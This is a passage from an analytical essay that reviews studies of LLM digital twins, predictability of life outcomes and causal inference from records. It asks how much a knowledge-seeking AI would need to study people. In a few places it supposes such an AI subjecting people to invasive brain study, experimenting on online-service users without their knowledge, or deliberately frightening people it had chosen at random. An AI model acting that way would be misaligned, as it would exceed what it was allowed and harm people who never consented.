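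The questions may largely explain the difference from the 19 studies. Only about 4% of the panel's test questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Far more were about migration, housing, work and income, where facts constrain one another. For example, someone who has said they own their home is unlikely to be paying rent. The returns also diminished, and the last quarter of the questions added almost nothing to the average correlation.

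*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use people's past answers to predict later ones. The data came from the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households repeatedly, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 received only information from before 2023. On the panel's regular surveys, GPT-5.4 picked the person's exact answer 47.8% of the time without any personal information, and 53.1% of the time with a summary of the person and the most relevant of their past answers. Gemini did best, at 53.6%.

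The same information helped much more with the group, reducing the distance between the spread of GPT-5.4's answers and the spread of the human ones by about 42%. Even so, the models' answers did not sort people into the same types as their real answers did. Marciaga, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in American surveys about flu. Their models generally reproduced how common each belief and behaviour was, but were worse at reproducing which ones went together in the same person.

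The models in the Dutch study did best on questions that most people answer alike and on people whose answers were common. They did worst on unusual people. That could be acceptable for an AI whose only goal was to forecast an election, but a completeness-seeking AI would still have the most to learn about the people the models predicted worst.

Groups can be easy to predict because they resemble one another. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a laptop. In opinion surveys, it got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. On questions held back from its training, about 4.5% of its predicted answers for a group would have had to move to a different option to match the real ones. Using the national figures for every group gave an error of about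 5.6%. The model reduced that error by about a fifth, which is useful, but the national figures alone provided most of the accuracy.

All these studies used answers to surveys. Most records people leave are less orderly and may reveal much less about them. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as the person who wrote the posts. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and providing more posts did not steadily reduce the error. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often gave answers close to the average.

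The study tested GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and much stronger models are now available. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the person's personality scores instead of the posts, its answers matched the scores fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Its main difficulty was therefore inferring personality from the posts. A stronger model might infer more from them, or the posts might contain little information about personality.

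### Would better models close the gap?

Newer models have not always made better twins. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with more recent open models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but GPT-4.1-mini had already reached 71.7%. On single questions, most correlations between people's answers and their twins' answers were below 0.30.

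One reason may be that companies don't train their models to behave like ordinary people. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to be a helpful assistant that reasons correctly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that contains 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants. In the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the base model predicted people better in almost every comparison.

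The differences were small. Training to follow instructions worsened the predictions by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training to reason by 0.14. But the gap is growing. In the Qwen family, the loss in accuracy from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though newer base models predicted people better. Most studies use assistants as twins, so they may underestimate what a model could learn from the same records.

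Further training can also improve predictions if it teaches the model to imitate people. Centaur outperformed its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews and answers. It then matched people's survey answers 75.2% of the time, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model. But Qwen had an advantage because its training included other people's answers to the same questions.

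The Psych-201 study also tested whether models predict someone better when given the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. These details made almost no difference, changing the predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. The models already had the participant's earlier choices in the experiment, which may have left little for the personal details to add. Watching a few rounds of a game seems to be a better way to predict someone's next choice than collecting this background information.

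Digital twins may also make poor use of the information they have. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) had GPT-5.4-nano predict whether 30 people from Twin-2K-500 would buy each of 20 products. With each person's full survey history, it was right 57.3% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Accuracy rose to 62.3% when the researchers replaced the history with answers to seven relevant questions, about restraint in spending and taste in brands, and a rule for when to apply them. The larger GPT-5.4 with the full history did not do significantly better than this.

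The extra five points came from information the twin already had, so a failed prediction doesn't prove that the records lack the answer. But the participants made the same choice 85% of the time when asked again, which leaves a gap of about 23 points that neither the better selection of answers nor the larger model closed.

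## Is the remaining error noise, or something that could still be learned?

When a digital twin gets Ana's answer wrong, the cause may be something lasting about her that the twin missed, or a whim she wouldn't repeat next week. An AI deciding whether to study her further needs to know which. No measurement can reduce error that is pure chance, so a brain scan or a year of surveillance would be wasted effort, even for an AI whose goal was to learn everything about her. If the twin missed something lasting, there is still something to learn, but the AI might learn it by reading her records more carefully or by asking her.

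If Ana rates free buses 6 out of 7 and her twin predicted 4, the extra two points could reflect a settled opinion or a good mood. Finding out which requires at least a second answer from her to the same question.

### Asking the same question twice

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used such second answers to estimate how much of what twins miss could be learned. Its main data came from Twin-2K-500, whose participants had answered some questions twice, a few weeks apart. The researchers split the answers to 49 of these questions into parts.

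Suppose people rate free buses at 4 out of 7 on average, and Ana rates them 6 the first time and 7 the second. Her ratings are 2 and 3 points above average. The part of this difference that recurs when she answers again is the stable signal, and the part that changes is noise. Ana's two answers alone don't show how much of the difference is stable, but the answers of 2,000 people allow a good estimate of how large each part usually is.

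Write s for a person's stable signal on a question and n for the noise, so that the deviation on any one occasion is s + n. If the noise is equally variable on both occasions, and is related neither to s nor to the noise on the other occasion, then the correlation between people's first and second deviations is

r = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(n))

where Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.612. The stable signal therefore makes up 61.2% of the variance in deviations, and noise makes up the other 38.8%.

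The twins' predictions accounted for only 5.28% of that variance, about a twelfth of the stable signal. So a better predictor could have got most of what the twins missed about individuals right.

The stable signal has two parts. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, and this general tendency accounts for 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The other 54.8 points are specific to the question, as when Ana rates free buses higher than her general tendency would suggest. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific signal.

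This failure doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy scores. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original accuracy test and added a baseline that predicted each person would give the average answer of the other participants. The baseline scored 75.6%, compared with 72.7% for the twins. It also beat the language model in the three other datasets the researchers examined. The twins' predictions did contain some information about individuals. When the researchers shuffled the predictions for the 19 later studies among the participants 10,000 times, the share of variance explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%.

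### Better reading, or one more question

Ahn and colleagues also tried an older method, ridge regression, on the records used to build the twins. It predicts an answer by adding up facts about a person, each multiplied by a weight, and keeps the weights small to limit the effect of coincidences in the data. For each question, the researchers chose the weights using some participants' records and answers, then predicted the answers of others. The regression explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations, nearly three times as much as the twins. In the 19 later studies it explained 9.00%, compared with the twins' 4.44%.

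The comparison favors the regression, which could learn from other people's answers to the same question. It could find, for instance, that people who score high on thrift tend to reject a certain offer, whereas the language model had to infer this from general knowledge. But other people's answers are records too, and an AI with access to everyone's records would have plenty of them. The result therefore still shows that the records held more information about individuals than the language model extracted.

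Asking the person works better still. A participant's own earlier answer recovered 58% of the question-specific signal, and missed the rest because that answer was itself noisy. The table below compares these methods on one scale. Its two figures for earlier answers are calculated from the correlation of 0.612 and the assumptions about noise above.

| What the prediction uses | Share of variance in deviations explained |
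|---|---|
| The average answer to each question | 0% |
| A language model with the person's records | 5.3% |
| Ridge regression on those records, with other people's answers | 15.4% |
| The person's own earlier answer | about 37% |
| The average of four earlier answers | about 53% |
| The whole stable signal | 61.2% |

The figure for four answers is optimistic, since people who remember what they said last time may repeat it to be consistent. Still, a few more questions would reveal much of what the twins miss about Ana, although someone who saw only their 5.3% might conclude that it was hidden in her brain. Neither asking her more questions nor making better use of her records is invasive.

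More training does not automatically make a model use records better. Toubia and colleagues had lightly trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on data from 500 of the participants, and it recovered about a tenth as much of the question-specific signal as the version without that training. A second model, trained for the 19 later studies, also recovered less of this signal after training, even though the spread of its answers became more like that of people's answers.

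It is also unclear how much more information the records contain. The twins did fairly well on ten questions about support for government policies, where the question-specific signal they recovered was 13.4% of the variance. On 29 unrelated questions it was 0.4%, although people's answers to those were almost as stable. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the records contained a lot about politics and little about the other subjects, or whether the model was simply better at using political information.

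Asking is also limited to questions that somebody has thought of, and Ana would lose patience long before an AI seeking complete knowledge of her ran out of questions. A stable answer may also be untrue. If Ana always says she rides the bus to help the environment, when she is really afraid of driving, her earlier answers will perfectly predict her later ones without revealing her fear.

### When a twin can stand in for a person

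Twins might be useful without being very accurate if they let researchers study fewer people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call this statistical substitutability in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* Twins have it for a particular quantity, such as average support for free buses, if a study with fewer people plus twins can estimate that quantity without bias and at least as precisely as the full study would have.

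Suppose a city planned to survey 1,000 people but reached only 900. It has twins of those 900 and of many thousands of other residents. It can average the twins' answers and correct the result by the average gap between the 900 people and their own twins. This removes any general tendency of the twins to be too favourable or too hostile, but it can't supply information the twins lack about who is more favourable than whom. If ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, the twins can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ², however many of them the city creates. To make up for the missing tenth of the sample, ρ² has to exceed 0.1, which means a correlation above about 0.32.

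For this reason, it isn't enough for twins to match the average. If someone shuffled the twins' answers among the residents, the average would stay the same, but each answer would belong to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues found something close to this in the Twin-2K-500 data. In an experiment on framing, where people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, the wording shifted people's answers by 0.761 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.941. These average effects were fairly close, but among people who had read the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was only 0.003.

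Across the experiments Wang and colleagues examined, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. The researchers then ran 500 simulations for each of 12 experiments, in which the study fell 10% short of the Twin-2K-500 sample, and the twins never made up the shortfall.

The researchers also tried an easier case, a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where knowing someone's party should help a great deal. GPT-5.4 did best of six models, with an average correlation of 0.222. No model reduced the variance by more than 6.9%.

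A low correlation can mean that the twin is poor or that the person's answer is mostly noise, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The repeated answers suggest that noise is not the main problem. If 61.2% of the variance is stable in these experiments too, a twin that captured all of it could in principle let researchers study about 40% as many people. Those still needed could be volunteers who answer a questionnaire.

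### Predicting how a life will go

Survey answers are an easy case because researchers can ask the same people again and see how much their answers change, whereas they can't repeat a childhood to see whether it turns out the same way.

In 2017, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, to find out how predictable lives are. They described it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had been laid off.

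The organizers scored the 160 teams by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model that used only four facts about each family did nearly as well. Although the teams used many different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Sara McLanahan, one of the organizers, thought that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

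Like the six outcomes, most others in the study were hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and a model using only the most informative fact typically scored 0.01 lower. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Composite measures, which average several related answers, were somewhat easier to predict (median 0.06) than single answers (0.02). Cantrell and colleagues had expected this because averaging cancels some of the noise.

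### What the families said

To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children's grades had been far from the predictions. They divided the error into two parts. Let Y be a child's grades, X everything the study recorded about the child up to age nine, and f(X) the prediction made from it. Then

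E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

where E stands for an average over children and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which arises because children with identical records still get different grades. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average for children with those records. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error. To reduce the irreducible error, someone has to record something else.

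Both parts are probably large in this study. Even if each of the 12,942 pieces of information were a yes-or-no answer, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. An algorithm therefore can't look up what happened to other children with exactly the same record, and has to estimate which differences matter.

The interviews gave examples of irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 and reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered. The father's death and the move to the basement both happened after age nine, so no question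 or scan at that age could have recorded them.

Other causes were already present but missing from the data. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey had said at nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview she described fights, and times when her mother threw her out of the house or called the police. Her average was 1.25, less than half what the best model had predicted.

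Lundberg and colleagues learned all this by interviewing people who had agreed to it. A question about who looked after Lola in the mornings, or a fifth answer for Hennessey to choose from, might have improved the predictions for those two children. But the families gave these explanations years later, and many children with helpful neighbours or violent homes will have turned out differently. The researchers found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

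Newer methods might reduce learning error. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LifeSentence* that conventional methods do badly partly because they discard the order of events in a life. They wrote life histories out as text and trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on them, so that the model could also use what it had already learned about people from other writing.

### An estimate of chance

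A Dutch contest tested that idea on one outcome. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some teams used government registers covering about six million people, with most records going back to the mid-1990s. One team trained a model on sequences of life events, and another trained a language model on life histories written as text. Both had an F1 score of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a more conventional method. F1 is high only if a model identifies most of the people who have a child and is usually right when it predicts one.

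Other teams used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people, and the best scored an F1 of 0.76. Births were more common in the survey group, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but the survey model also made smaller errors than the model based on decades of official records when the researchers tested both on the same people. The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A model using only the answer to that question scored 0.64.

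Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score any model could reach. They simulated people who had fixed intentions and always acted on them, leaving only three things to chance: how long conception takes, whether a pregnancy ends in a birth, and whether contraception fails. A model given all other information about these simulated people scored between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey group, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76. Better data or methods might close some of the gap, although chance in relationships or employment may account for part of it.

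The ceiling on predictive accuracy could be higher than the simulation suggests, because some couples conceive more slowly for genetic or environmental reasons and the simulation treated those differences as chance. Sivak and colleagues note that biological data could in principle predict part of this variation, but this would require information about individual menstrual cycles and events inside cells, which will probably remain unavailable.

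### Noise depends on the measurement

A measurement channel is one way of observing a person, such as text, location data or a brain scan. What looks like chance through one channel may be predictable through another. In the notation for entropy introduced earlier,

H(Y | records) ≥ H(Y | records, brain data)

Y is whatever the observer wants to predict, such as whether Ana will take the bus. H is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and the vertical bar again means "given". The left side is the average uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of her records. The right side is the same quantity when her brain data is also used. The difference is the information the brain data adds, which may be zero.

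Suppose that, judging from Ana's records, she is equally likely to take the bus or drive, which is one bit of uncertainty. But she tends to drive when she has slept badly, and a morning brain scan would reveal her tiredness well enough to predict her choice 80% of the time. That would reduce the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so 0.28 bits of what looked like noise from her records alone could be learned from the scan.

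They wouldn't be noise to someone who asked her how she had slept, either. If her answer predicted her choice as well as the scan did, and the scan revealed nothing else that mattered, the scan would be useless to anyone who had already asked. An AI considering invasive study should therefore start from what it would know after using gentler methods:

H(Y | records, answers) − H(Y | records, answers, brain data)

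where "answers" means whatever people would tell the AI if it asked. The size of this difference depends on what brain measurements add in practice, which only experiments can show.

An AI could also overestimate the value of a scan if it judged that value by its own errors. H(Y | records) is the uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of the records, and a real model's uncertainty is higher because it uses them imperfectly. The ridge regression showed that some of the twins' error came from this imperfect use. An AI that attributed all its errors to missing data might subject someone to invasive brain study for information it could have learned from the records it already had.

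The 38.8% of variance that Ahn and colleagues call noise also depends on the channel. It is whatever changed between two answers given weeks apart, which could include a misread question, a bad night or a real change of mind. A sensor worn on the day might predict some of it. Some of the rest might be chance that no channel could resolve, but the AI's failure to predict it would not establish this. A completeness-seeking AI would therefore always have to consider whether another channel would explain the remaining error, a question that an AI that only had to schedule buses could ignore.

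## Can records show how people would respond to something untried?

A model that perfectly predicted everything in the records might still fail to predict what would happen if someone changed the situation. Suppose a city texts half of its commuters, asking them to take the bus on Monday. 60% of those texted take the bus, compared with 40% of the others. The city must then decide whether to text everyone next time.

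At least two explanations fit these figures. In one world, recipients and non-recipients are alike, and the message persuades people to ride. In the other, it has no effect. Half of the commuters are keen on buses, and 80% of keen people ride on a typical Monday whatever anyone sends them, against 20% of the rest. But keen people sign up for the city's messages more often, so they make up two thirds of recipients and one third of non-recipients. The shares who ride are then

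recipients: (2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 60%

non-recipients: (1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 20%) = 40%

| | The message works | The message does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who ride | 60% | 60% |
| Non-recipients who ride | 40% | 40% |
| Riders if the city texts everyone | 60% | 50% |
| Riders if the city texts nobody | 40% | 50% |

Records that show only who received the message and who rode are identical in the two worlds. A model could learn from them that Ana has a 60% chance of riding if she is among the recipients, and it would be right in either world. Records of a million more commuters would show the same percentages. The model can therefore predict well without knowing which of the two causes produced the records, although Sutskever argued that predicting text well requires understanding what produced it.

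### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates with illness. The first level, seeing, includes what a symptom tells us about a disease. The second, doing, includes whether an aspirin will cure a headache. The third, imagining, includes whether the aspirin stopped yesterday's headache, which depends on what would have happened without the aspirin.

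Pearl writes P(ride | message) for the share of riders among people who happened to get the message, and P(ride | do(message)) for the share who would ride if the city sent it to everyone. The first is 60% in both worlds, while the second is 60% in one and 50% in the other. Pearl argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that statistical data alone are not enough to answer questions about the effects of an action.

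In 2022, Bareinboim and colleagues proved a result that *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) calls the causal hierarchy theorem. Roughly, for almost any arrangement of causes, some other arrangement would produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to at least one intervention. "Almost any" means that an arrangement picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

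The theorem implies that some questions about interventions stay open, but not that all do. It also concerns observations with no added assumptions, and people usually have some. For example, anyone looking at records of weather and bus tickets knows that ticket sales don't cause rain.

Similarly, an experiment can show the effect of sending people a message without showing what each person would have done otherwise. Say the city tosses a coin for each commuter to decide who gets the message, and again 60% of recipients and 40% of the others ride. The message therefore raises ridership by 20 points. It may have persuaded 20% of people and put nobody off, or it may have persuaded 60% who would otherwise have driven and put off 40% who would otherwise have ridden. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because the city can't both send Ana the message and withhold it on the same Monday.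 Even a ruthless completeness-seeking AI couldn't remove this uncertainty just by running more experiments of this kind. It would also need to know enough about how people work to calculate what each of them would have done.

### When watching is enough

If the city also has records of how often each commuter rode last year, it can compare like with like. In the world where the message does nothing, 80% of keen people ride with or without it, and so do 20% of the others, so its apparent effect disappears. To forecast what would happen if everyone got the message, the planner weights each group by its share of all commuters, instead of its share of recipients:

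P(ride | do(message)) = Σₖ P(ride | message, k) P(k) = (80% × ½) + (20% × ½) = 50%

where k stands for the kind of commuter, keen or not. This is the backdoor adjustment, which *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) describes as a way to eliminate the confounding effect of another factor, here keenness.

The adjustment works only if the records contain enough information about whatever influences both who gets the message and who rides. If last year's trips are a poor guide to keenness, some of the false effect will remain. Each group of similar commuters must also include some who got the message and some who didn't. If the city had texted every keen commuter and nobody else, it would have no keen commuters without the message to compare them with.

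Sometimes an experiment happens by chance. If a fault at the phone company had deleted half of the texts at random, that would have been equivalent to the city's experiment, and the logs would contain the result.

None of this helps much with free buses if no bus in the city has ever been free, because the adjustment needs some people who paid nothing. At best, the planner could extrapolate from lower fares.

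### Checking the records against trials

Medicine is a good field for testing such adjustments, because researchers can compare an answer from records with one from a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss did this for 32 trials of medicines, using three American insurance claims databases. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, the team behind this project, RCT-DUPLICATE, picked trials whose treatments, main outcomes and entry rules could be measured in such data, so these were favourable cases.

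The correlation between the results from records and those from trials was 0.82, and it was 0.93 in the 16 cases where the records allowed a close imitation of the trial. These figures come from a larger review by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, which covers 106 comparisons from 49 studies. Across all 106, the correlation was only 0.58, rising to 0.83 in the 62 that imitated their trials closely. The records didn't systematically exaggerate or understate the effects. But the records and the trial agreed on whether there was a statistically significant effect, and in which direction, in only half of the pairs.

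The review attributes the disagreements mainly to mismatches with the trials, such as differences in patients' age or sex, rather than to an inherent inability of observational data to give valid answers. The method of analysis also matters a great deal. A Swedish study that carefully imitated a trial found almost no effect on deaths, as the trial had. Traditional analyses that introduced survivor bias, which can arise when a treated group includes only people who lived long enough to start treatment, reversed the association.

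These results may be too encouraging about untried treatments. Every imitation in the review came after the trial's results were published, and only about a third of the studies had publicly registered their plans, so researchers may have left some failures unpublished. The review also mentions earlier work by Hemkens and colleagues, in which studies of routine health records that came out before the corresponding trials tended to overestimate the benefits markedly. Looser designs may partly explain this, but an AI considering a new treatment would, like those studies, have no trial result to check against.

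Nearly all the comparisons were about drugs. The review left out behavioural, educational, financial and policy interventions, partly because they depend so much on context. But someone curious about people would mostly want to know about those interventions.

Advertising is closer to the city's text message, because platforms try to show ads to people who are likely to respond. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, in *Close Enough?* (2023), compared estimates from adjusted records with the results of hundreds of randomized experiments on Facebook ads. The records included thousands of facts about each user, but the adjusted estimates typically made the ads look much more effective than they were. In earlier Facebook research, Gordon and other colleagues had found that adjustment often failed to recover the experimental result. Perhaps the records lacked the facts that mattered most, such as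 who already meant to buy something that day.

### Records of past experiments

A defender of records can reply that many of them describe interventions, including a century of psychology experiments, clinical trials and tests by companies. If another city randomly chose which people to text, a model can read the result, and nobody has to repeat the experiment. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because a report of an experiment contains information about the effects of an intervention, even for a model that only reads it.

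In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer after seeing each version of the materials, then subtracted one version's average answer from the other's to get a predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. An earlier draft, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so the model wasn't simply remembering results.

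GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at judging their size. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that it predicted effects about twice as big as the real ones. This kind of error doesn't lower the correlation. If three messages raise ridership by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. But if a message must raise ridership by at least 3 points to cover its cost, a city relying on the model will choose the second message as well as the third, and lose money on the second.

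Halving every prediction wouldn't fix this, because the exaggeration isn't the same everywhere. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, GPT-4o-mini's raw predictions of how often people would click on different versions of news headlines recovered only 39% of the real effect. Shrinking them with a correction learned from survey experiments would have made them worse. An AI choosing a correction for a new kind of intervention should have at least a few real results from something similar.

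*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used language models to predict the results of experiments on people in their ordinary surroundings, rather than surveys. *The AI interviewer* reports that the predictions were about 78% accurate over 276 experiments. It also describes a study by Cui and colleagues that used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a text message might work only on people who live near a bus stop. A planner who knew only the average effect could decide whether to text everyone, but not whom to text if the budget covered half the city.

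Evidence on entirely new situations is mixed. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The language models' ratings then matched people's ratings significantly less well, though the size of the drop varied by model. This suggests some of the earlier agreement depended on familiar wording.

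An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Pathbreaking paper on AI simulations of human behavior* (2025) describes AI agents built using human data from a few strategic "seed" games. Tested on 1,500 games drawn at random from a set of 883,320 new ones, the agents on average predicted people's play better than game theory did, and better than agents without the human data. For a few other new games, they also did better than the most relevant published human data. This shows that data from a few experiments can improve predictions across many related situations. But the new games were conceptually related to the seed games, so the results don't show how well agents would predict behavior in a situation unlike anything anyone has studied.

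### Right about answers, wrong about effects

A digital twin's accuracy on survey questions is weak evidence that it can forecast the effect of an intervention. Suppose support for free buses rises from 45% to 50% after people read a leaflet. One model predicts 55% and 60%, which is ten points too high both times but gets the five-point rise right. Another predicts 48% and 47%, so it is only three points off each time, but it wrongly predicts that the leaflet reduces support.

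Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found with real data that models can predict individual answers fairly well but still misjudge the effects of interventions. They used an experiment that tested 11 interventions to influence climate attitudes and behaviour on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions trained on human data, with errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 23 for the regressions. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

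Showing the models examples from similar people gave the best match with individual answers, but it increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude's predictions of what people would do for the environment, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A researcher with no experimental results to check against would have picked this method because it matched individual answers best, without knowing about the larger error.

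The models also seemed to link people's actions too closely to their beliefs. Belief in climate change correlated with action at only 0.11 among the human participants, but at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, and at 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a theory linking values to behaviour. When Li and Ji rewrote some of the interventions to argue for the opposite conclusion, the predicted attitudes generally shifted to match, but the predicted actions moved in no consistent direction. Perhaps, because writing is full of opinions, these models had learned more about how arguments change opinions than about how arguments change behaviour. More capable models may do better, but showing this would take experiments on people.

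### What an AI would still have to test

Records can also teach an AI how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert that experimented to learn what caused what, then used what it had learned to reach a goal. The agents never acted for themselves during training. Afterwards they could discover and use causal links absent from their training data, but only because the researchers then let them intervene. A language model that has read thousands of methods sections may similarly know how to test whether free buses would get Ana out of her car, without knowing the answer.

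An AI restricted to records would therefore be weakest at predicting responses to interventions with no close precedent, the exact size of effects, which people respond, and actions as opposed to opinions. People often volunteer for experiments on such things, and researchers can tell them openly that they will be assigned to groups at random. For *The time sensitivity of aspirational interventions*, researchers emailed postgraduate students at the University of Glasgow to invite them to join a randomized trial of a webinar about role models. The students signed consent forms before answering any questions, and the researchers compensated them for their time.

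The city could settle its own question in this way. If it recruited 400 commuters and texted a random half of them, the typical error in the difference between the groups would be

√(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.4 × 0.6/200) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

A true effect of 20 points is about four times as large as that, so the city would very probably learn whether the message works. Records can make such experiments cheaper. A model could rank a hundred draft messages so that volunteers need to try only the five it ranks highest. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* focuses on another use, in which researchers run a randomized experiment on people and use a model's predictions to supplement the human answers, not replace them.

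Volunteers may differ from everyone else, but the planner can adjust for this if the relevant differences are in the records. Commuters who know they are in a study may also ride the bus to please the researchers. To avoid this, volunteers can agree in advance to a study that won't reveal its purpose until it ends. Small effects are a harder problem, because detecting a one-point effect as reliably as a 20-point effect takes 400 times as many people, or about 160,000. Few studies can recruit that many volunteers, which is one reason an AI might prefer to experiment on the users of a large online service without their knowledge.

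There are also experiments nobody would consent to, such as one testing how people behave when they believe their children are in danger. Wars and disasters have left records of such situations, but the victims weren't chosen at random, so the records have the same problem as the city's text messages. To avoid that problem, an AI would have to choose people at random and frighten them itself.

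## Is predicting people the same as knowing how they work?

Even an AI that could run any experiment and predict what Ana would do in any situation might not know what happens inside her when she does it. Predictive sufficiency means knowing enough about a person to predict a stated set of behaviours as well as possible. Mechanistic completeness means knowing the parts and processes inside the person that produce the behaviour. Reaching predictive sufficiency could take much less study of people than reaching mechanistic completeness.

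### How much of the past a predictor needs

Statisticians call a summary of some records a sufficient statistic if it predicts as well as the full records do. With R for the records, T for the summary and Y for the behaviour to predict, the condition is

H(Y | T) = H(Y | R)

The smallest such summary is made up of what Shalizi and Crutchfield call causal states in *Computational Mechanics* (1999). Two histories belong to the same causal state if each possible future has the same probability after either one. An observer can then merge them without losing any ability to predict what comes next.

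Suppose Ana takes the bus 90% of the time if she took it the day before, and 50% of the time if she drove. A ten-year log could contain any of 2³⁶⁵⁰ sequences of trips, but for predicting her only the last entry matters. All the sequences that end with the bus form one causal state, and all those that end with the car form the other. In the long run she is in the bus state five sixths of the time, so the entropy of the state is

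−(5/6) log₂(5/6) − (1/6) log₂(1/6) ≈ 0.65 bits

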